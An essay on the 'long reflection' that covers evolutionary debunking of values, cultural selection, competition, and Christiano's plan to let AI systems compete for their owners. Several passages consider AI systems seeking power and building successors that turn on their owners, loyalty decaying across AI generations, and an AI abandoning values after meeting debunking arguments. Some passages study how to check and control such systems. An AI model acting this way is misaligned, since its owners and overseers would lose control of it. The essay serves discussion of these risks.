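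*Can Moral Realists Deflect Defeat due to Evolutionary Explanations of Morality?* explains that these replies assume a particular moral claim and use it to show that people's moral beliefs are mostly reliable. But almost anyone could do this. Joe, who was brainwashed into caring only about paperclips, could say that paperclips are good, that the brainwashing led him to value them, and that the brainwashing therefore led him to the truth. Enoch and Skarsaune can fairly answer that everyone has to start from some moral assumption, and that the goodness of survival or pleasure is a much more sensible one than the goodness of paperclips. That may be enough to keep a realist from giving up, but it won't reassure anyone who already doubts the assumption.

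Skarsaune's other point, which is more useful for judging a reflection, is that evolution's influence seems strong where pleasure and pain are involved and weaker elsewhere. People may have an innate tendency to return harm for harm, but Christian ethics forbids it. Nietzsche attacked the admiration for altruism, and many people have come to reject favouring their own group. Reflection has evidently turned people against some of their evolved tendencies, although Street would say that it relied on other evolved tendencies to do so.

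The argument about pleasure also has an odd consequence for the large families. If selection continued for ten thousand years, people might come to enjoy noisy, crowded households far more than anyone does today. On Skarsaune's view, such households would then be good for them. But it wouldn't follow that raising a large family was the best way to spend a life, or that earlier generations had been wrong to prefer quieter homes.

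### Our present values were selected too

If being shaped by selection disqualifies a value, it seems to disqualify the values people already have, including the ones that make them worry about selection. A test that rules out every value can't help anyone choose between them. Rejecting values because they were imposed has the same problem if upbringing imposes everyone's first values.

A realist could accept part of this. If past selection was a poor guide to moral truth, present values deserve less confidence than people usually give them. But more of the same selection wouldn't make those values more reliable, so even if it has already distorted them, that is no reason to stop resisting it.

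On Street's own anti-realist view, by contrast, value comes from people's present attitudes, however they came to have them, and people ought to want whatever survives when they test those attitudes against one another. If these people are later replaced by new generations who care about something else, the newcomers' values haven't survived a test against the old ones, so the people alive now have no reason to regard them as an improved version of their own.

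The newcomers can say the same about themselves, and on this view they would be right. The anti-realist can't show that either generation is mistaken. But someone deciding today whether to trust the outcome of a reflection has to judge by her own standards. She can reasonably distinguish a descendant who disagrees with her because of an argument she would have found convincing from one who disagrees because the people she would have agreed with had fewer children.

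She can also doubt some of her present values without doubting all of them. Dale and Saad list philosophers who have used evolution to debunk particular attitudes, such as the desire for retribution, egoism, and the conviction that humans matter more than other animals. These narrow arguments leave other values in place for judging what to do next. They are also easy to abuse, since someone can apply them only to the values she would like to be rid of. Evolution explains parents' love for their children at least as well as it explains the desire for revenge, but hardly anyone takes this as a reason to love their children less.

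### Debunking and the values of machines

Dale and Saad ask what such debunking arguments imply for people who choose values for powerful AI systems. Those people might give a system human preferences, the result of a procedure such as a referendum, or a moral standard such as benefiting all sentient beings. The arguments could affect each choice. People might themselves want the system to discount preferences with a dubious origin. If humans turned out to be biased against digital minds only because their ancestors never had any to cooperate with, that would undermine a rule excluding digital minds from the referendum. A moral standard might lose some of its support if evolution explained too well why people believe in it.

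A machine might also come across a debunking argument after its release and change its values in response. Dale and Saad doubt that designers could prevent a very capable system from thinking of such arguments. Training it to accept all of them would quickly leave it with the wrong values, and training it to accept only the plausible ones could go wrong too. It might learn to reject prejudice against other species as a relic of tribal life, and later reject the importance of friends and family for the same reason. It would also know that humans, whose own values came from natural selection, helped shape its values.

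They recommend that designers prefer a system that changes its values too little over one that changes them too much. People can later correct a system that wrongly keeps a value, but one that wrongly gives up a value may do something irreversible first. They propose a parliament of AIs with very different outlooks that can act only when most or all of its members agree. In one suggested test, three copies of GPT-4 would play a utilitarian, a deontologist and a defender of common sense. They would read made-up evidence that evolution explains why people think early death is bad, then vote on whether to kill someone in return for a slightly larger budget. A single vote against would prevent the killing. The members wouldn't know that the victim was imaginary.

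The same caution makes sense when humans reflect on their values, as long as wrongly doing nothing is safer than wrongly acting. Dale and Saad acknowledge that it sometimes isn't, as when a car is about to crash. Waiting also isn't safe for everyone. If the belief that animals matter less than humans is only a product of evolution, animals will be harmed while people wait to be sure.

### Nobody did it

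Another objection is that selection has no manipulator. The dean wronged Beth by hiring people to change her values, but when a value spreads because its holders have more children, no one has done anything to the people who end up with it, so it seems strange to call the result imposed.

This is right about blame, since parents of large families have nothing to apologize for. But a process can produce untrustworthy values without anyone being at fault, as in the last of Pereboom's stories about Professor Plum, where nobody designed anything. If a fungus in the flour made a village eager for war, the villagers would have good reason to distrust their enthusiasm, whether or not an enemy had put the fungus there.

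However, the fungus damages each villager's judgement, while differences in birth rates don't. A catchy slogan that works because people are tired or frightened resembles the fungus, and the values it leaves them with may be imposed on them. If a value has spread only because its holders had more children, each person may still hold it as her own and may have thought about it carefully. But her thinking doesn't explain why the value became common, so *humanity* didn't adopt it by reflecting.

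Counting can sometimes show which of these happened. Suppose the share of people who value large families rises from 20% to 30% in one generation. If the children of people who held the value make up 30% of the new generation, and hardly anyone has changed their view, births explain the whole rise. If they make up only 20%, converts must explain it, and researchers can ask the converts what changed their minds. They may not know, but their answers can still be informative, especially if they can describe an argument that persuaded them and would also have persuaded people in the previous generation.

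### Weeding out mistakes

Selection can also remove errors. The belief that a poisonous mushroom is safe doesn't last long in a community, and bad values may disappear in a similar way. If a society despises learning or can't tolerate criticism, its rivals may overtake it. On this view, centuries of competition test values severely, and it would be foolish to ignore which ones survive.

Values and beliefs that have survived selection have passed a test, but what it tests depends on what eliminated the people or ideas that failed. Eating poisonous mushrooms kills people, so selection tends to favour accurate beliefs about which ones are safe. A group that gives a tenth of its food to old people who can no longer work may lose to a group that lets them starve, but this hardly shows that caring for them was a mistake. Survival under selection is reasonable evidence about how to survive and grow,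 but it is biased evidence about what is worth surviving for, because selection favours whatever helps people survive and grow.

Some kinds of selection are much better than this. Scientific theories compete, and scientists drop the ones that fail experiments. In a good discussion, the arguments that withstand criticism spread. In such cases, the selection consists of people being convinced by reasons, so selection alone doesn't disqualify a value. Selection gives grounds for doubt when an idea's success depends on something other than its ability to withstand criticism.

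Institutions strongly influence which kind of selection takes place. Eric Schliesser (2022), in *On What we Owe the Future, Part 3*, complains that MacAskill thinks of society in terms of cultural evolution but pays little attention to institutions as selection mechanisms. He also points out that most of MacAskill's examples of long-lasting values owed their success to conquest. If a religion covers a continent because its kings had better cavalry, its popularity reflects their military strength rather than the merit of its values.

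### Hanson's opposite worry

The economist Robin Hanson thinks the real danger is that there is now too little selection. In *Our Big Oops*, he compares a culture to a car, which stays on the road only if its driver sees well and corrects course often enough for the car's speed. Cultures, in his view, stay on course if there are many different ones and the failures die out quickly relative to the pace of change.

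Three hundred years ago, conditions were good for selection among cultures. There were hundreds of thousands of peasant cultures, which changed slowly and largely independently. War, famine and disease constantly put them under pressure, and a culture that adopted a harmful custom was soon replaced by its neighbours. Since then, the peasant cultures have merged into a few hundred national ones and then, among the world's elites, into more or less a single culture. Cultures now rarely die out. The world economy doubles in less than twenty years, and the most admired people are activists who change customs for reasons that have little to do with survival.

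Hanson isn't worried about firms and technologies, which still compete fiercely, but about norms that nobody can easily change alone, such as when people marry and how many children they expect to have. *Trying to understand Hanson’s Cultural Drift argument*, which summarizes a talk he gave in 2024, traces this worry to the biological claim that selection between species matters more than selection within them. In *Abstraction Worsens Drift*, Hanson describes people as inheriting their values from cultural ancestors, whom they choose by a few simple biases. Selection then acts on the people and communities that made those choices, but if it is weak, the biases determine which values spread.

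Hanson uses "drift" more broadly than biologists do, to include both random change and predictable movement back towards the habits of foragers, who lived before farming and its discipline. He suggests that this movement may explain why people now have more leisure, travel, democracy and promiscuity, and less war, religion, self-control and fertility. He expects the world's population and economy to peak and then decline, and innovation to stop.

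Small religious groups would then come to make up most of the population. According to Hanson, the Amish and the Haredim, who are strictly observant Jews, have been doubling in number about every twenty years. If such groups made up one person in 4,000 and everyone else's numbers stayed level, they would be a majority after twelve doublings, or 240 years. This assumes that their children keep staying in the group and having large families, which is a strong assumption over 240 years. But it shows how soon a reflecting majority might be outnumbered if it stopped replacing itself.

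Hanson's account is a useful reminder that ending competition wouldn't ensure good values. With little selection, fashion and luck still affect values, and people may mistake the result for progress. But the values he calls maladaptive aren't necessarily worse, since "maladaptive" here means only that their holders leave fewer descendants or successors. Many people would say that democracy and leisure are improvements, and that abolitionists were right to be activists, regardless of what farmers needed to believe a thousand years ago.

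He replies that "maladaptive lineages go away". Anyone who wants her descendants to achieve something needs them to exist. This is a good reason to want one's values to be compatible with survival, but it doesn't make survival the standard for judging them. Values can also be passed on without biological descendants. Benedictine monks have no children, but their order has lasted for about 1,500 years by recruiting new members.

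His remedies also show the drawbacks of strong selection. He considers breaking the world up into many small, isolated cultures, or bringing back some poverty, war and disease, and finds none of these attractive. Schliesser describes a milder version of the same trade-off. The Hundred Schools of Thought, a period of great philosophical variety in ancient China, is also known as the Warring States period. Schliesser thinks the absence of an empire helped produce this variety, but that variety doesn't require permanent war.

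### Values that win by competing better

Weak selection pressure could become much stronger than anything peasants faced if people settle other planets or build machines that compete with one another. Carlsmith (2025), in *Video and transcript of talk on can goodness compete*, asks what would happen then to things like pleasure, beauty, leisure and concern for the weak. Competition rewards power, which isn't the same as goodness, so anyone willing to give up some goodness for power seems likely to do better.

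Carlsmith thinks people often confuse two different problems here. In an arms race, both sides would rather have fewer weapons and spend the money on something else. They are stuck, but they want the same outcome and can reach it if they find a way to trust each other's promises. He is fairly optimistic about problems like this.

The problem is harder when one side has no wish to stop. The *strategy-stealing assumption*, which Carlsmith credits to Paul Christiano, is the idea that people with good values are at no inherent disadvantage, because they can copy whatever their rivals do. Someone who wants to fill the universe with happy people can gather resources exactly as a rival who wants paperclips does, and use them differently at the end. But suppose the rivals are what Carlsmith calls "locusts", who want only to grow and consume as fast as possible. They might burn an entire galaxy to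 reach the next one 1% sooner. Nobody with another use for the galaxy would copy that strategy, and there is no bargain to offer the locusts, because they don't regard the burning as a waste.

Locusts are an extreme case, and Carlsmith admits that he chose them to make the assumption fail. The assumption can also fail in more familiar ways. Some people won't lie or torture even when it would help them win. Some values may be easier to talk people into than others. People who don't mind what their descendants value needn't use resources on preserving their own values. People who reflect less may move faster, even if they make mistakes by their own standards.

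The last of these is an especially awkward problem for a long reflection. Half the world's wealth might belong to people who spend time and money working out what is valuable, and the other half to people who don't. If the second group's wealth grows 3% faster per generation, the first group will own only about 5% after 100 generations. Even if it has reached excellent conclusions by then, it will have little power to act on them.

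The same result can also come about more gradually. Most people want money and influence for the sake of something else. Those who come to want them for their own sake, as misers do, never stop to spend them, so under strong competition they will tend to end up with more. Carlsmith describes this as a gradient towards the locusts. It resembles Nguyen's value capture, except that people who resist the change fall behind those who don't.

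It is uncertain how bad a locust world would be. Its inhabitants would have to be intelligent to build spaceships and outwit their rivals, and if consciousness comes with intelligence, they might be conscious. They might also be more varied than the usual picture of endless paperclips. Carlsmith is less hopeful about love and kindness, since strong competitors have little reason to be nice to the weak. Locusts also might not win, because competitive strength depends on the environment. Carlsmith gives the example of a shark, which beats a gorilla in water but loses to it on land. A commenter on the talk estimated about an 80% chance that whoever reaches resources in space first could easily defend them, in which case locusts could consume only what they reached first.

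Carlsmith still thinks it plausible enough that unlimited competition would end very badly, and he concludes that the best futures would probably require some limits on it. He finds that conclusion frightening too, because somebody would have to decide which values were too competitive to allow. This reminds him of Cronus, who ate his children after hearing a prophecy that they would overthrow him.

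## Keeping a long reflection apart from competition

Few people would trust anyone to decide permanently which values are too competitive to allow. A more modest aim is to protect people from competition while they work out what they value.

Competition can put outside pressure on a long reflection and change what people end up valuing, whether or not the new values are any better. A country that expects an invasion tends to silence its pacifists, however good their arguments are. A company whose owners spend a year asking whether its products do any good may go bankrupt before they finish. Politicians facing an election use the arguments that win votes. And if whoever reaches an empty star system first can keep it, every system may be taken while some people are still discussing how to use them.

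Paul Christiano argued in 2021 that competition pushes people to become good at winning fights, to hand decisions to whichever AI is available first, and to adopt whatever ideology spreads best. When people deliberate, they can instead become who they want to be and wait to rely on an AI until they trust its judgement more than their own.

### Stopping the contest

The obvious solution is a pause. Suppose two rival countries, Eastland and Westland, decide to stop competing until they know what they want. They would have to do roughly the following:

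1. Agree to stop fighting, and also to stop any economic development that could give one of them an advantage later.
2. Let each other's inspectors check that they have stopped.
3. Think about what they value, separately and together, and try to settle their disagreements.
4. Lift the restrictions once they have agreed what to do.

The first step is very demanding, because a country that learns to build better tractors can soon build better tanks. A pause also shifts the balance of power. If Westland's strength is its army and Eastland's is its AI industry, a halt to AI would favor Westland, and Eastland would probably refuse it.

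Each country would also be tempted to cheat. Suppose each gets 3 points a year while both pause and 1 point while both race. If only one races, it gets 5 and the other gets nothing. Eastland can gain 2 points by cheating for a year, but if Westland finds out and starts racing too, Eastland gets 1 point a year instead of 3 from then on. A government that expects to stay in power for several years wouldn't cheat. But if a year's head start puts Eastland permanently ahead, it keeps getting 5 points a year and does better by cheating.

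Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better* (2025) applies similar reasoning to an *intelligence explosion*, in which AI systems rapidly develop better AI systems. Forethought is fairly hopeful that the United States and China could agree to slow one down. Neither government would want the upheaval of an economy that doubles every six months, and each would probably catch the other cheating. But when AI is improving fastest, a country might overtake its rival before the rival noticed. A pause is therefore hardest to keep when technology advances fastest, which is also when people would most want time to think.

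### Letting machines compete

Christiano's own proposal was *decoupling*, or making the result of deliberation independent of competition going on at the same time. He counted a pause as a special case, in which the deliberation finishes before the competition starts. People have always been able to decouple the two a little by competing first and deliberating later. But if Eastland and Westland fight for fifty years and then reflect, most of the people reflecting will have grown up during the war, and it will have influenced what they care about.

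He thought AI could make decoupling much easier. His plan has four steps:

1. Each country, or each person, gets AI systems that reliably try to do what their owners want.
2. The AI systems compete on their owners' behalf. They earn money, bargain and fight if they have to, and they keep the owners safe.
3. The owners' own efforts soon make hardly any difference to the competition, so they can ignore it and spend their time deliberating.
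4. When they have a clearer idea of what they want, they tell the AI systems how to use the resources they have gathered.

The plan relies on the strategy-stealing assumption, that people with good values can copy whatever their rivals do. The plan doesn't require the owners to become anything like galaxy Joe. Christiano expected technology to approach its limits within 50 to 100 years, and perhaps much sooner, but he wanted the people deliberating to keep living recognizable lives. They would talk, raise children and change themselves a little at a time, because people have the most experience with that kind of moral change and the most reason to trust it.

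For the plan to work, several things have to be true:

- The AI systems are trustworthy. If they want power for themselves, the best way to compete is to build machines that will later compete with their owners. The future would then depend on whatever goals the most capable machines happened to have.
- Each side's share of resources is secure. The machines compete much faster than people talk, so Westland may have won before the two countries agree on anything. Both would have been glad to promise early on to treat the loser with respect, since neither knew which it would be. Once Westland has won, it has much less reason to promise.
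- The people deliberating are safe from attack. If Westland can bomb Eastland whenever it dislikes what the Eastlanders are concluding, it has a say in their conclusions. (It may also be able to influence them by talking to them, which is harder to guard against.)
- People who deliberate less gain no advantage. If Westlanders let their AI systems do as they like while Eastlanders insist on understanding every big decision, Westland's systems will act faster and may end up with nearly everything.

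Christiano suggested some ways to keep shares secure, which he admitted were pretty weird. The two countries could agree not to look at the competition's results until they had struck a bargain. Or they could agree that, long afterwards, the winner would divide things according to a careful prediction of the bargain they would have struck without knowing who won. The countries have to make either promise early, and someone has to make sure the winner keeps it.

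### Three ways it could go

Whether people can deliberate without falling behind depends partly on how well AI systems can pass on their values to their successors. The table lists three possibilities.

| What happens | What would bring it about | What becomes of values |
|---|---|---|
| One AI system improves itself until nobody can challenge it | Progress is sudden and happens in one place, and the system keeps its goals while rewriting itself | Its goals decide the future, and competition stops mattering |
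| Many AI systems build successors that share their values exactly | Progress is spread across the economy, and designers learn to copy values without error | The mix of values at the start becomes permanent |
| Many AI systems build successors that only roughly share their values | Copying values reliably remains difficult or expensive | Values keep changing through chance and competition |

Christiano's plan requires nearly perfect copying from one generation of Eastland's AI systems to the next. If each generation is a little less loyal than the one before, the systems may be using the resources for other purposes by the time the Eastlanders know what they want.

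Eastland can try to prevent this by testing every new system thoroughly. But testing takes time, and a rival that doesn't mind who inherits its power can skip it. Britain would have founded very few colonies if it had needed to be certain that each would stay loyal. It lost its American colonies, yet they spread its language and much of its law across a continent.

Carelessness is also a disadvantage, since someone who takes no interest in what her successors are like will soon have none that resemble her. Competition would therefore tend to favour a moderate amount of care. It would probably favour less care where there is new territory to seize or an unfamiliar technology to adopt, because speed helps most there and successors are hardest to check. If so, values would keep changing for as long as there were new territories or technologies.

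But checking may become easy. Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025) describes how a government could have a human-level AI enforce a constitution indefinitely. The government would store copies of the original AI in several places and occasionally reload one to check whether later versions had kept to their purpose.

If this works, the Eastlanders could reflect for a thousand years and still have loyal AI systems. But it would work equally well for a dictator who never intended to reflect. Decoupling needs the same technology that makes lock-in possible, so it matters a great deal who uses it first and for what.

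### Does competition keep people reasonable?

Christiano favoured removing competition on balance, but the idea frightened him. A community that reasons badly usually loses ground to those that reason better. If its share of resources is guaranteed, it can keep reasoning badly and eventually spend that share on something insane, while everyone else can only wait for its members to come to their senses.

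Wei Dai, who has written about these problems for years, thought the danger was much greater. In a reply to Christiano, he suggested that human deliberation may have got this far only because of competition. According to Dai, today's standards of reasoning, which came from the European Enlightenment, spread largely because Europeans conquered other countries, or because other countries adopted the standards to avoid conquest or to catch up in living standards. He thought that without such pressure, standards might deteriorate and nobody would know how to stop it.

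He described two ways this could happen. People use beliefs partly to show what sort of person they are, so standards of reasoning can change without direction, as fashions do. New technology can also disrupt good habits without anyone intending it, as he thought cable news and social media had done. In the past, groups that happened to adopt good standards did well, and the standards spread with them. In a decoupled world, good standards would not give groups this advantage.

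Dai guessed that more than half of the future's potential value would be lost because people deliberate badly. Christiano guessed that about 10% would be lost through easy failures, which the wisest people alive today could avoid, and another 10% through hard ones. He thought competition might prevent about half of the easy failures but few of the hard ones. On his figures, removing competition would therefore lose about 5% of the future's value, which is worth accepting if competition would otherwise do more damage than that. Dai's figure is harder to use this way because it covers every kind of bad deliberation and doesn't separate out the loss that competition would prevent. Neither based his numbers on data or a model.

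They disagree about whether people recover from bad ideas. Christiano saw little evidence that societies backslide permanently. He thought violence or insecure property played an essential part in many of the scenarios where things got much worse, and decoupling is meant to prevent both. Dai granted that he had no direct evidence of permanent backsliding, but he thought standards were already slipping, and he asked why Christiano seemed so sure that almost everyone would eventually recover. He said that people in local policy debates had begun to weigh arguments by the speaker's race or sex, and that several people close to him, including one he had trusted with a lot of his money, had become convinced that the 2020 American election had been stolen.

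Dai's examples are weak evidence for his view of competition, because they come from a country with fierce elections, competitive markets and powerful foreign rivals, and people there held these beliefs anyway. But the lack of evidence for permanent backsliding isn't very reassuring either. Nobody has ever seen a world in which everyone is rich and safe for centuries, so we would have no record of one going wrong even if that were likely.

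They agree more about what would make a mistake permanent. Christiano said his first 10% came mainly from people's ability to lock in a bad view, rather than from ordinary failures of reasoning. He thought bad deliberation was about as important a problem as getting AI to do what people want, and guessed that it received between a tenth and a hundredth as much effort.

Dai (2026) returns to the subject in *The Long (Self-)Correction* and lists human flaws that more time to think wouldn't fix by itself. For example, people are bad at philosophy and don't realize how bad they are, and much of their morality is a competition for status. Humanity has somehow made progress on such flaws over a very long period, and his main hope is that it may make more if nobody gains the power to derail the process. He therefore wants to preserve the conditions in which progress happened. But those conditions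 have always included a good deal of competition, and nobody knows how much of it was necessary.

### A world without growth

Other critics think a long reflection would make people worse at thinking. In *What We Owe the Future* (2022), MacAskill wrote that a society isn't morally better just because its people have more children or its economy grows faster. The critics fear that later generations would take this as a reason to hold back economic growth, and that people would think less well in a stagnant economy.

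When armies and firms compete, those that misunderstand the world lose battles or money. Without such competition, ideas can still spread because they are fun to believe, make believers look good or make dissent shameful. Defenders of the criticism point to universities, where colleagues' opinions matter more than they do in business and bad ideas can survive longer. In an economy that doesn't grow, one person can get richer only if someone else gets poorer, so people would put their efforts into arguing for a larger share, starting from the conclusion that they deserve one.

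It isn't obvious that any of this would harm *moral* reasoning, since winning battles teaches people about artillery, not justice. The critics' best answer is that habits of thought carry over from other fields to moral reasoning. Engineers have to follow long chains of reasoning and admit their mistakes, and a society that respects engineers will probably have more philosophers who can do the same.

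They also mention Japan, which largely shut out the world from the 1630s to the 1850s and, in their view, produced no great advance. That is unfair, because the mathematician Seki Takakazu was using determinants by 1683, about ten years before Leibniz described them in Europe. Japan did fall behind in industry and weapons, which shows that isolation can be dangerous if one's rivals don't also isolate themselves, but not that it stops people from thinking.

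The best reply to the criticism is to keep most kinds of competition and give up only the dangerous ones. A ban on settling the stars needn't stop engineers from designing a better water pump and testing whether it works. Christiano suggested that countries might compete to be good places to live instead of fighting wars. Careful people could also ask which of their choices would make them lose under open competition, and whether they stand by those choices anyway. A community that gives a tenth of its food to the old would see that this puts it at a disadvantage and keep doing it, but if it had also stopped testing its medicines, it would hopefully recognize that as a mistake.

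MacAskill proposed letting people move fairly freely, since people wanting to live in a society is some evidence in its favour. This would keep some pressure on societies that treat their members badly. The test is imperfect because a pleasant society may depend on other societies. If one country raises the children and another is slightly nicer for childless adults, migrants may favour the second, though it couldn't survive without the first. MacAskill also wanted to stop any country from becoming populous enough to conquer the rest. That might mean closing the most popular country to newcomers, which would remove the test where it is most informative.

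Prosperity and safety could influence values in a way that has little to do with competition. Many people become devoted to a cause because they are desperate about the state of the world. If a long reflection starts only when the worst problems are under control, fewer people will feel that desperation. People's values may then be calmer, and perhaps more complacent.

### Hanson's attack

Hanson (2021), in *‘Long reflection’ is crazy bad idea*, objects that a long reflection would have to prevent nearly all large changes, not just a few dramatic ones. Within a few decades, many small choices can add up to changes that are extremely hard to reverse. Nobody decided that cities should be built around cars, for instance, but rebuilding them now would be very expensive. Hanson argues that preventing such changes for centuries would require far stronger and more intrusive coordination than preventing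 a nuclear war does, amounting to a world government.

Hanson adds that people would get used to a static world of discussion, and many would come to think it ideal. If ending it required a strong consensus, a small group could keep it going forever. He also quotes Felix Stocker, who asks why people would ever want to stop if they could really spend 10,000 years on philosophy together.

In a comment on *The Long (Self-)Correction*, Toby Ord responds to the first point by saying that Hanson is attacking a straw man. He says neither he nor MacAskill proposed banning all new technology until the reflection was over. They wanted to delay only radical steps, such as building superintelligent AI or spreading humanity through the galaxy, until people had found a way to take them with little risk or decided that the risk was unavoidable. In *Robin Hanson on the Long Reflection*, an online discussion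 of Hanson's attack, someone similarly suggested forbidding only changes that nobody could reverse even in principle, and allowing those that would be extremely hard to reverse. Hanson answered that, if cost doesn't matter, it isn't clear that anything short of total extinction is irreversible.

Hanson is right that there is no sharp line, but a treaty can list particular acts without a general theory of irreversibility, as the ban on atmospheric nuclear tests did. Sending a ship out of the solar system at nearly the speed of light is an easy act to include, since nobody could catch the ship.

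The narrow version of the long reflection therefore avoids the objection that it needs to control everything, but it also protects much less. Over a thousand years, languages, religions and families would keep changing, and some values would spread because the people who held them were richer or had more children. Ord may accept this, since he thinks of the reflection as continuing the messy progress of the last three thousand years. But banning only starships and superintelligence wouldn't satisfy someone who wants a reflection free of selection pressure.

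Rules for ending the reflection partly answer the worry that it might never end. Forethought recommends making major new laws and institutions explicitly temporary, so that they lapse unless people renew them. Thomas Jefferson thought every constitution should expire after 19 years, because the earth belongs to the living. In the 1960s, the countries that set up Intelsat, the first global satellite network, began with interim agreements, which helped persuade countries other than the United States to join. Negotiations for permanent agreements started five years later.

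If the ban on leaving the solar system lapsed every 20 years unless renewed, a small group that wanted endless discussion couldn't use a veto to prolong the ban. But if renewal required near-unanimity, a small group that wanted to leave could end it. Requiring a simple majority would give neither group that much power, though it wouldn't help if most people had come to think a static world ideal.

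Part of the disagreement is about which future to hope for. Hanson's *The Age of Em* describes a fast, crowded economy of copied human brains, which many of his readers find horrifying. He said in the discussion that he would prefer even an unconstrained version of this to an *eternal* long reflection, and he doubted that constraints chosen after a long reflection would improve it. Someone who considers that world a disaster will accept a greater risk of getting stuck in a long reflection to avoid it.

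### Who holds the shield?

If the nations accept the narrow version and create an agency to stop anyone from leaving the solar system, that agency will have to be very reliable, because a single escaped ship might be enough to settle much of the universe according to the values of whoever built it. Forethought says that once civilization can use the sun's whole output, a few minutes or hours of that energy would be enough to send small, extremely fast spacecraft to every star system in the Milky Way and to other galaxies. Each could carry an AI and tiny robots to build an industrial base.

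If 1,000 groups can launch one and the ban lasts 1,000 years, there are a million chances for someone to get away. To have even odds that nobody does, the agency has to keep each group's chance of getting away in any year below about 1 in 1.4 million. It can hardly do that without knowing what every large laboratory and launch site is doing, and perhaps what the people who work there are planning.

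Some of the groups the agency had to stop would look harmless. A community might grow rich from a technology that had a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of killing everyone. After 500 years there would be a 61% chance that nothing had gone wrong, and the community would probably regard the agency as a bully. The agency would have to either let the risk continue or use force, in which case the pause would have started a war.

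An agency this strong would have power over the reflection as well as over its enemies. Its staff would keep their jobs only as long as the reflection went on, so they would have a reason to keep finding questions that needed study. They would also know which philosophers were talking to which engineers. If the agency led people to believe the ban was wise by keeping critics away from them, their agreement would not justify the ban, on Bernard Williams's principle that accepting a justification for power doesn't count in its favor when that same power produced the acceptance.

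The institution that shields the reflection from competition could then itself give grounds for rejecting the result. Its power over starships would affect people's values only if someone used it to influence what they hear, say or dare to think. Few people believe that a coastguard uses its guns and radar to shape their religion, for example. But a coastguard answers to a government that voters can remove, and it has rivals in other countries. Forethought points out that worldwide institutions face no such rivals, so they may last longer whether or not they deserve to.

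A short mandate doesn't remove the danger. Forethought uses "lock-in escape velocity" for a process in which leaders who are secure for 10 years use that time to secure their position for another 20, then use those to secure it for 40 more. Surveillance that an agency introduced to catch starships would help them do this. Stocker raised a related problem with starting the reflection. Making humanity safe may require momentous and irreversible decisions about who governs the world, and these are some of the decisions that people wanted to reflect on first.

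Ord would still deal with the urgent dangers before starting the long reflection. Dai doubts that humanity can be secure before it has corrected most of its flaws, because until then people might end the process early out of overconfidence or make a mistake they can't undo. If he is right, the people who design the safeguards will have the same flaws as the people those safeguards are supposed to protect.

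An AI could replace the human staff and enforce only the ban. It would have no career to protect, and outsiders could perhaps inspect it to check that it had no other aims. But somebody would have to write its instructions and decide who could change them. If nobody could change them, the people who wrote them would govern everyone who came later. If a committee could, the committee would have the power that the AI was supposed to keep from people.

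### Smaller shields

Less powerful arrangements, such as giving everyone secure property, might be enough for some purposes. If each community owns its share of resources and nobody can take it, communities can reflect at their own pace, and the authorities only have to protect the boundaries. Even that might be unnecessary if defence is much easier than attack, which Forethought thinks could be true of star systems.

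However, secure boundaries preserve whatever division people start with. Under a finders-keepers rule, the stars go to whoever is most powerful when the first ships leave, and in an auction they go to whoever is richest. Most of the universe would then belong to people who won a competition before the deliberation began, even if the deliberation itself were perfectly free. To divide the stars fairly in advance, people would need to know much more about space settlement than they do. Christiano thought it more realistic to agree on a procedure for dividing them that leaves room for surprises.

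Communities could also separate for a long time and meet again when they were ready. No single agency would then have power over all of them, and a mistake in one needn't spread to the rest. But they would learn less from one another, and one of them might use the time to prepare an attack. Christiano suggested that they could share detailed records of what they had done while apart. This would help if the records were accurate, but a community planning an attack would fake its records.

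A third approach is to limit the binding commitments people can make. According to Forethought, people may one day be able to edit their own minds, so a zealot could make himself certain of his religion whatever evidence he later met. AI could also enforce treaties that later generations could not cancel. Christiano was inclined to restrict some of these commitments, though he acknowledged that this would be paternalistic. The zealot can fairly complain that the rule stops him from living as he thinks best. But he could still believe, worship and teach his children. The rule would only prevent him from making himself or them unable to reconsider.

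Such a limit needs much less enforcement than a general pause, at least while only a few companies can edit minds or build AI systems that enforce treaties. It also addresses what Christiano saw as the main cause of easy failures. However, it would do nothing about an ordinary war, and a country that refused to sign might gain an advantage by binding itself to carry out its threats.

### How long people can wait

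Delaying the settlement of the stars would in itself forfeit very little. Christiano estimated that each year of delay loses about a billionth of the future's value, because distant resources move out of reach. At that rate, 10,000 years of reflection would lose one part in 100,000, and would be worthwhile if they improved the future by even slightly more than that. Ord thinks a few thousand years would be ideal, and has calculated that humanity could wait up to millions of years before losing an appreciable fraction of what it could reach.

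Competition sets a much earlier deadline. Once one group can send ships that nobody can catch, the others must stop it, join it or let it take what it reaches. Some ships would travel so far that their crews and descendants could never talk to the rest of humanity again, so a shared reflection would no longer be possible. Forethought thinks large-scale settlement could become possible surprisingly soon after an intelligence explosion.

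Ordinary human deliberation may be too slow for this. Christiano first imagined that people would have ten years or more, perhaps a generation, but then conceded that even this might be unrealistic. His best guess, held without much confidence, was that people and their AI systems would quickly reach agreements that kept slow thinkers from losing their shares. Some people would then spend years or decades on Earth deciding what to do with their shares.

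Those early agreements could leave open the question of what is valuable, as long as they kept ships from leaving for a while and gave the people who were still thinking some claim on what the ships might reach. Forethought suggests adding a clause to new space laws that makes travel beyond the solar system, or ownership of anything there, depend on international agreement. Other restrictions could take effect only when an intelligence explosion had begun, or when the space economy had grown to 1% of the size of Earth's. Most governments don't expect anyone to settle the stars within the next few decades, so they might accept such terms now without much argument, but this is also why hardly any of them are discussing the subject.

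## Protecting a reflection from persuasion and from its own advisers

Suppose governments accept such terms, and the people reflecting no longer have to fear invasion, bankruptcy or someone else's starships. They will still talk to one another, and probably to AI advisers as well. Since force can no longer settle the future, anyone who wants to shape it has to change people's minds, and some of the effort that used to go into armies may go into persuasion.

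Lukas Gloor's *The “Moral Uncertainty” Rabbit Hole, Fully Excavated* describes what reflecting might be like for one person. It distinguishes the *reflection environment*, everything the person could do while she reflects, from the *reflection strategy*, how she uses that environment. Gloor's favourite environment is somewhere comfortable, such as a mansion by a lake in a forest, with the outside world paused. A superintelligent AI adviser knows many schools of philosophy and tries not to favour any of them. It can simulate conversations with historical figures, or experiment on copies of the person to learn what she would value if she had grown up poor or read the same books in a different order. When she has finished, she gives the adviser an exact statement of her values.

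Suppose Joe moves into the mansion. He has to make some choices before he has learned anything. If he goes alone, he may get lonely, and his loneliness may affect what he concludes. If he brings friends, he will want to impress them and will sympathize with whatever they care about. If he lets the adviser improve his mind, he has to decide whether to trust the man who results. Gloor also lists several things that could go wrong:

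- **Breakdown.** The place is strange and the options are endless. Joe might fall apart, or settle on some values in a hurry just to be done with it.
- **Addiction.** He asks for a simulation to compare different kinds of pleasure. Centuries later he is still in it and has forgotten most of his ideals.
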